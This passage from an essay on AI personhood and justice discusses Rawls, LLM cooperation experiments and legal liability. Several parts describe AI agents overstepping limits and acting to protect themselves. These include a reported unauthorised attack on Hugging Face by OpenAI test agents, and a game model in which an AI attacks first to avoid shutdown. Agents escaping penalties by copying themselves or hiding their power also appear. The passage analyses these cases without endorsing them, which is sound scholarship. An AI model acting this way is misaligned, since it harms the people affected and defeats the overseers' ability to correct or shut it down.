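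One difficulty for Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument is that "Extend" and "Rethink" are not neutral either. A citizen who believes that only sentient beings can have claims will see her state give votes or money to things she regards as empty machines. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can reply that Rawls's conception never mentioned sentience, so they have added nothing to it. But Rawls wrote it for human beings, whom both sides counted as sentient, so leaving sentience out did not settle any dispute between them.

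They do not think any current system is a person. In their view, today's language models reason well about ethics but act on that reasoning inconsistently, and the idea that one could pursue its own good over a lifetime is still fanciful. They expect the two powers to appear only if developers design systems to have them.

They also warn that some of their arguments would probably fail on *A Theory of Justice*, because they often rely on the rule that a political conception must avoid disputed doctrines, and the earlier book has no such rule. It describes a sense of justice as involving an effective desire to act justly, so a reader of that book may argue that nothing without feelings can desire anything. §77 still gives the agent equal justice unless the reader is right about desire, in which case the agent never had the first power.

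### Claims before admission

If the program on the shore did have both powers, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it would have claims before any society accepted it as a member. They reject the idea that people may decide whether to treat such an agent as a person, because persons are, in Rawls's phrase, "self-authenticating sources of valid claims". If these powers give an agent its status, a parliament that votes to admit it acknowledges that status rather than creating it.

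*Political Liberalism* offers limited support for this outside a democratic society. Rawls drew its idea of the person from the public culture of democracies, and he had in mind claims on their institutions. In *The Law of Peoples* he also chose not to base human rights on the moral powers. §77 is therefore more useful for showing that the program has claims even on an empty shore, although parts of Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's case may fail under it.

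Even §77 would support only a claim to fair institutions, not a ready-made list of rights. Ben's natural duty not to injure others would also forbid him to wreck the program for fun. His promise to clean the panels would bind him if he and the program shared a practice of promising, and they seem to, since the program proposed the bargain and kept its side. It is less obvious what would count as injuring the program. Pausing it for a week and then restarting it might do it no harm, but if Ada could be paused in the same way, she would lose a week of her life with other people.

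### Giving justice and being owed it

In §77 Rawls writes, "Those who can give justice are owed justice." Being owed justice here depends on what someone can do, not on earning it by being useful, so an agent that had never met anyone could qualify. This doesn't imply that those who can't give justice have no claims.

Rawls's sentence has an awkward result for an agent with only one of the two powers. A program that settled disputes with perfect fairness but had no aims of its own could give justice, so the sentence implies that people would owe it justice in return. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that nobody needs to justify anything to an agent with no ends that others could help or hinder. It is hard to say what people could give such a program, other than the chance to keep settling disputes fairly. The capacity to give justice seems to support a claim only when the agent also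 has aims of its own.

Whether any artificial agent can give justice is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun having groups of language models play games that economists designed to study human cooperation.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play fifteen rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group. With all seven in one group, an agent got back about 0.23 of each token it contributed (1.6 divided by 7), so each agent earned the most by giving nothing. But if everyone gave everything, each received 32 tokens instead of keeping 20.

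Before contributing, the agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target, and each spent on reward gave its target one. The table compares three of the models with people in an earlier experiment of the same kind.

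| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama's agents gave about as much as people did but hardly ever punished anyone. The model o1-mini, trained to reason at length before answering, mostly gave little or nothing. In one round, its stated reasoning was that a group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation, so free-riding would bring the highest return. This resembles Hobbes's reasoning. The models are all well over a year old, and each result comes from at most five runs, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

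Because the agents chose their own group, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sanctions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a more direct comparison. Letting players pay to punish one another raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that could be compared. Contributions fell most among the models that punished most. Rawls defended penalties on the assumption that they make people more confident in one another, but they evidently didn't do so in some groups of artificial agents.

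How much a model contributes in such a game doesn't show whether it has a sense of justice. One of Llama's agents said it gave its tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", and hoped to influence how others rewarded it. Ben might return Ada's boat for a similar reason. A model that keeps its tokens may wrong nobody, since the game has no stated purpose. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against treating the behaviour as evidence of moral reasoning.

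Conduct that looks loyal can also have another explanation. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that contributions from models in the Qwen 2.5 family stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, whereas human contributions fell. The models didn't reduce their contributions even in a round they knew to be the last, when nobody could retaliate. Teo attributes this to the models recognising the type of game and following a pattern they have learned for it, without revising their beliefs about the other players. If so, they never worked out that cheating would benefit them, so they weren't resisting a temptation to cheat. To find a sense of justice, researchers would need to see the same principles guide an agent across unfamiliar situations, including ones where it understood that it would gain by breaking them.

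### When nobody can tell

In *Debatable AI Persons*, the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers how people should treat systems that might be conscious persons or might be ordinary artefacts. Treating them as property risks the moral equivalent of slavery and murder. Giving them full rights risks sacrificing human lives for nothing. A rescuer who gave full rights to systems with a 15 per cent chance of being persons would have to save two of them rather than one human being, even though probably neither was a person. Giving them the protection that animals have would stop people abusing them for fun, but would still let people kill them for a good enough reason.

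A fourth option is to weight rights by the probability that the systems are persons. If that probability is 15 per cent, the rescuer would save seven systems rather than one human being, but not six, because seven times 0.15 is just over one. Each system might get 15 per cent of a vote. This is a reasonable way to spread a risk, but it gives no system what it has a right to, because each has either a whole claim or none, depending on whether it is a person. A judge who thought there was a 15 per cent chance that the boat was Ada's would not conclude that she owned 15 per cent of it.

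Schwitzgebel thinks the fifth option, patchy rights, may be the most workable. The systems would have full rights in some areas and none in others, perhaps protection from assault but no vote and no right to reproduce. Property is difficult, since an agent that owns nothing depends on other people's goodwill, while one that can own without limit could become enormously powerful, so he suggests a cap on income and wealth. If the systems are persons, though, they would still be second-class citizens, and he would prefer that people not create such systems unless truly necessary.

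His dilemma makes sense only if a system can have a claim that people have failed to recognise. On the enforcement view, or on a recognition view that requires actual recognition, people would only need to check whether anyone enforces or accepts the claim, and there would be no further right to overlook.

Schwitzgebel's advice comes too late for an agent that already exists. The right response to such an agent depends partly on what it asks for. Giving the program on the shore a vote, or saving it before a drowning sailor, could require great sacrifices from other people. Cleaning its panels would take Ben an afternoon, and he has already had his net mended.

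## The legal status of artificial agents and how law could reach them

Whatever moral claims the program may have, it has no legal rights or duties of its own. Even if it ran its workshop in a state with courts and police, it could not sue Ben for leaving its panels dirty, because no court would accept it as a claimant, though an owner might sue on his own account. If it had torn Ben's net instead of mending it, Ben would have to look for an owner, or the firm that made the program, to sue.

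### Personhood in parts

A legal person is an entity that a legal system treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. It need not be human or feel anything. A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease, and sue or be sued, but it cannot marry and generally cannot vote. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community can separate, granting whichever ones solve a practical problem.

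Leibo and colleagues use a ship as one example. Suppose a freighter rams a pier, and its owner is hiding behind shell companies abroad. Under maritime law, the pier's owner can bring a case against the freighter itself. A court can send officers to arrest it and, if nobody pays, sell it to cover the damage. Leibo and colleagues see this as a kind of personhood made up of responsibilities. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, deny that the ship is a person and regard such cases as a way to reach owners who are absent or unknown. A case can name property as a party without giving it legal standing, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, which the United States Supreme Court heard in 1828.

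Alexander and colleagues are more convincing about the ship, since it owns nothing and its sale takes its owner's property. But the pier's owner gets paid on either description. Courts can therefore reach a thing without giving it any rights, provided that officers can find it and hold it. Officers can do this more easily with a freighter than with a program that someone can quickly copy to another country.

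### Who answers for an AI system now

No country gives AI systems general legal personhood. Alexander and colleagues report that, as of 2025, every jurisdiction that had ruled on the matter classed them as objects. Some American states have ruled out personhood in advance. A 2022 Idaho statute bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. Utah's H.B. 249, passed in 2024, forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, stop them from owning property or running companies, and make their owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause.

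Such statutes determine what an AI system can do in a state's courts, but they can't determine whether anyone can wrong it, just as the laws that made slaves property couldn't determine what slaveholders morally owed them.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to look into a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for repairing damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality.

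When an AI system causes harm, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline tried to avoid liability by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

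Several parties may share the blame. In 2019 a Tesla using its driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Florida and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing by the road. In 2025 a jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. Alexander and colleagues think this approach is harder to apply when a system does something that neither its maker nor its user could foresee. Negligence usually requires that someone could have foreseen the harm. Legislatures can address such cases with measures such as compulsory insurance and strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of carelessness.

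In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' computer security skills, and nobody had authorised them to attack another firm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI contained the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI.

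OpenAI had to explain itself although it had not ordered the attack, and its agents could not have been defendants in any court. A Senate investigation does not determine liability, so it doesn't settle who must pay for conduct that nobody authorised. Questioning OpenAI was still sensible because the company could change how it trained and tested its agents.

### The case against AI personhood

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out a well-known case against AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person and could give it only some of the usual rights and duties. They object that those duties might be impossible to enforce. People could avoid liability by having a machine with no money do whatever was likely to lead to lawsuits. And if the machine violated someone's rights, the victim might have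 no effective way to hold it accountable.

A legal person without enough money can leave its creditors unpaid even when no machine is involved. Governments set up the International Tin Council to steady the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the Council was a separate legal person and that its member governments did not have to pay its debts. The creditors settled for a fraction of what they had lost.

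A legislature could prevent this by making an AI system liable in addition to its maker. But most victims would then sue the maker, who has more money, so the system's personhood would do little for them. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant are therefore persuasive about any AI system with an identifiable company behind it. Enforcing their approach would require courts, and officers who can seize that company's assets, but no new way of punishing machines.

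### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, defend giving AI systems legal rights as a way to protect humans, without claiming that the systems deserve those rights. They consider future systems that are about as capable as people, can carry out long plans, and have goals that differ somewhat from what their makers wanted. A company that owns such a system will want to switch it off or retrain it. Present law allows this, and the police would help if the system resisted. A system that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to act sooner.

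The table gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second. A human "attack" includes shutting the system down for good or replacing its goals.

| | **Humans attack** | **Humans hold back** |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI holds back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. Threatening the AI with punishment makes no difference, because it already expects people to shut it down.

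One possible remedy is a right not to be deleted, which Salib and Goldstein model as a law that leaves the AI something when it obeys humans who exploit it. Suppose humans could gain 5,000 from an AI that doesn't fight back, and the law makes them leave it *T* of that. The AI will obey only if *T* is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. But humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, and an AI that expects to be left alone does best by attacking. *T* must therefore be between 1,000 and 2,000. If humans could gain only 3,999 to begin with, no value of *T* would work. People would also be tempted to repeal the law later, because everything it gives the AI comes out of their own share.

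Salib and Goldstein therefore propose three rights that companies already have:

- **Contract.** An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and sue if the buyer didn't deliver.
- **Property.** It could keep the computing time it had earned.
- **Tort.** It could sue people who damaged it, so they couldn't get a better price by threatening to wreck it.

In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, so trading is the better choice for each as long as the other trades too.

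This turns the dilemma into an assurance game, like the one with the boat and the net. Mutual attack is still stable, because neither side wants to be the only one that trades. If the whole series of trades is worth *V*, and the AI thinks there is a chance *p* that humans will trade rather than attack, trading is worth *pV* to it on average. Attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Treating this as a single choice made at the start, the AI does at least as well by trading when

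*p* ≥ 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

The AI would have to be 99.9 per cent sure that the humans would cooperate if it expected 1,667 trades, 50 per cent sure if it expected 2,000, and only 20 per cent sure if it expected 3,000. Salib and Goldstein are optimistic because they expect trade to be worth far more than an attack. They also suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, so that the systems have some evidence of how people will behave.

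The two sides would also have to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 3,000 in total (3 divided by 0.001). The total can exceed 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade. These payoffs are invented, and real trades might be much more valuable. But an AI that expected the next government to cancel its rights would have good reason to discount later gains heavily.

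People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even if AI systems were better at everything, and give the example of a tax lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour. Doing her own tax return would take half an hour and lose her 500 dollars in earnings, so she pays a slower accountant 300 dollars to do it. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. But an AI short of energy might prefer not to share any with people, who need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument depends on which resource runs short.

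There is evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence reasonably supports the general idea, but it may not apply to artificial agents, which, unlike the people studied, might be able to copy themselves and hope to do without the other side altogether.

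Salib and Goldstein leave out several rights that people value. An AI with a right to improve itself might quickly become strong enough that it no longer needed to trade with humans. One with a right to reproduce could copy itself until its copies outnumbered people, and one with a right to privacy could hide how powerful it had become. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary for their purpose. They note that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts and property without a vote.

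### Who would hold the state to its promise

If the program sued Ben under such a law and won, the court could send a bailiff to Ben's house. But if the government decided to confiscate the program's savings, the bailiff would be working for the government. Everyone faces this problem when they hold a right against the final enforcer, but an AI would be worse placed than most citizens because it would have no vote, could not sit on a jury and would have no relatives in the police.

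Salib and Goldstein reject the idea that people and AI systems could simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case. Ordinary courts can enforce smaller bargains between them, but nobody enforces the larger peace, which lasts only while both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. Salib and Goldstein think governments would respect an AI's property to avoid losing its trade, just as they seldom tax foreign companies out of existence.

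That is a real incentive, but governments do not always act in their long-term interest. Salib and Goldstein themselves mention that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his loans from them came due. They add that inquisitors in Portugal targeted wealthy Jewish merchants for their money, and that foreign merchants then became reluctant to do business there. The damage to trade was foreseeable, but that did not protect the victims.

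An AI's best protection might be the people it traded with. A hospital that had paid for half of a research programme would want the government to leave the AI alone until it delivered the rest. Hospitals can hire lawyers, and their staff can vote. This could work well for an AI that many people relied on, but it would do little for one with nothing to sell. Such an AI would be as badly placed as the West African cotton exporter with almost no trade to withhold. Salib and Goldstein's argument gives people no reason to respect the rights of a harmless but useless AI, except perhaps as a signal to others. If such an AI has moral claims, somebody would have to defend them on other grounds.

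### Agents without an owner

The usual advice to sue the company behind an AI system fails if nobody can find such a company. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. They expect such cases to become common, because people may also hide their control of an agent behind shell companies or decentralised networks.

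An agent whose owner has died is less of a puzzle than they suggest, because it would probably still have an owner in law. People's property passes to their heirs, and in England whatever a dissolved company still owned normally passes to the Crown. But it would be harsh to make an heir pay for harm done by an agent he did not know he had inherited, and if the agent's controller had hidden himself well, the victim would have nobody to sue.

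For these cases, Leibo and colleagues propose that AI agents register before they can do business. An agent might have to put up money or take out insurance, and a court could take away its registration, as it could the ship. They compare the money an agent puts up to the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slaveholder let a slave use for trade. The slaveholder's liability for that trade was limited to the fund.

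A fund helps a victim who would otherwise get nothing. The limit is more worrying when the agent has an owner. If an agent with a fund of 50,000 dollars causes 2 million dollars of damage, the victim loses 1.95 million that the owner might have had to pay under an ordinary negligence claim. This is the liability shield that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared. Lawmakers could avoid it by using the fund only where no owner can be found, or by letting victims claim the rest from the owner.

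### Punishing something that can copy itself

An agent that can copy itself may escape penalties that work on people and companies. A human fraudster cannot easily change her face, fingerprints or friends. Leibo and colleagues point out that a banned agent might clone itself and obtain new credentials, like a dishonest trader who closes one company to escape its debts and opens another.

Suppose an agent can gain 5,000 dollars by cheating a customer, and losing its registration would cost it 20,000 dollars in future business. If the authorities are certain to catch it, it has a good reason to be honest. But if a copy can register under a new name for 500 dollars and take over the business, the penalty is only 500 dollars and cheating pays. A registrar could demand a deposit of more than 5,000 dollars, or refuse to register copies of banned agents. The deposit would exclude honest agents that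 couldn't afford it, and the ban would require a way to recognise copies.

Leibo and colleagues describe two approaches. In the first, each agent has a permanent identity, and a penalty falls on that agent alone. In the second, an agent may operate only within a network of supervisors and colleagues, who face milder penalties if they fail to control it. Like the joint liability of relatives under Somali *xeer*, the second approach gives others a reason to watch the agent, but it can also penalize them for something they did not do. The problem is stranger when agents are copies. If 700 agents running on the same model join an attack and 500 do not, the 500 may have done nothing wrong, but they might have joined too if given the same task.

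A court would need to identify an artificial agent before punishing it or holding it to a contract. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player in their model. In a note, they leave open how to tell one system from another, and suggest that copies which share goals and can coordinate may best count as a single decision-maker. That may be enough for predicting a war, but a court enforcing a loan would have to decide whether a copy made after the loan owes what the original borrowed. If neither owed the debt, an agent could escape its debts by copying itself. If both did, the lender could collect twice unless the law treated them as joint debtors.

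Most of the penalties Leibo and colleagues describe do not require force. Companies that provide AI models could refuse to serve an agent whose registration had lapsed, and other agents could refuse to deal with it because they would risk losing their own registration if they did. Leibo and colleagues compare these "digital outlaws" to the outlaws of medieval law. This is outcasting, which requires somebody to decide who is in breach but needs police only as a backup.

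Exclusion from trade would work best on an agent that had to buy from registered firms. An agent running on its own copy of a freely available model would not need a model provider, though it would still need computers and electricity. If a server's owner refused to unplug it, officers might have to do so. Exclusion also does not stop an agent that takes computing power without paying for it, or agents that attack a company without seeking to trade with it, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

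### A company's status or a human being's

Alexander and colleagues think that arguments about "giving AI rights" often confuse creating legal persons with recognising existing ones. A state creates fictional persons, such as companies, and gives them whatever rights serve its purposes. It may later take those rights away or dissolve the company. The state recognises human beings, who are already persons, by giving them a legal identity. This identity normally starts with a birth certificate and brings rights that officials may not withdraw for convenience, such as the right to life and freedom from slavery.

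Salib and Goldstein's three rights are of the first kind. They rest on human safety, so people could withdraw them if they stopped making anyone safer. Alexander and colleagues would keep today's AI systems as objects, but they tentatively favour legal identity for some future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities. They expect people to want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, and they think courts would have to resort to convoluted reasoning if they kept treating such robots as things. They also warn against half-measures. American slave law treated slaves as persons for some purposes and property for others, and Alexander and colleagues count the resulting contradictions among the reasons such arrangements cannot last.

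Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, accept giving agents only some of the rights and duties of a person. They would let an agent sign contracts without giving it a vote. They reject the distinction between recognised and created persons, and hold that communities confer all personhood. Companies are some evidence that such partial arrangements can be stable. Slave law also divided up the bundle of rights and duties, but its greater fault was surely that it denied freedom to people who had a claim to it.

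Alexander and colleagues' argument from coherence also fits awkwardly with their own distinction. If a state recognises persons of the second kind rather than creating them, it has to find out whether an AI system is one. Judges' work might be easier if the system were such a person, but that is not evidence that it is. Coherence is a better reason for creating a fictional person, which they think would not last. The moral powers or sentience would be a better basis for giving an AI legal identity, although Alexander and colleagues avoid relying on the system's welfare because people disagree about it.

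Legal identity would also require more from institutions than the other proposals do. A trade register can exclude an agent, but it can't stop the agent's owner from deleting it. Enforcing a right to life would require courts that could order the owner to stop, officers who could enter the building, and officials who would obey when the state was the owner. Registrars would have practical problems too, because the United Nations' working definition of legal identity includes a person's name, sex, and date and place of birth, and the identity ends when a death certificate is issued. They would have to decide what to record for an agent that someone started in Dublin, copied to Singapore and paused in both places.
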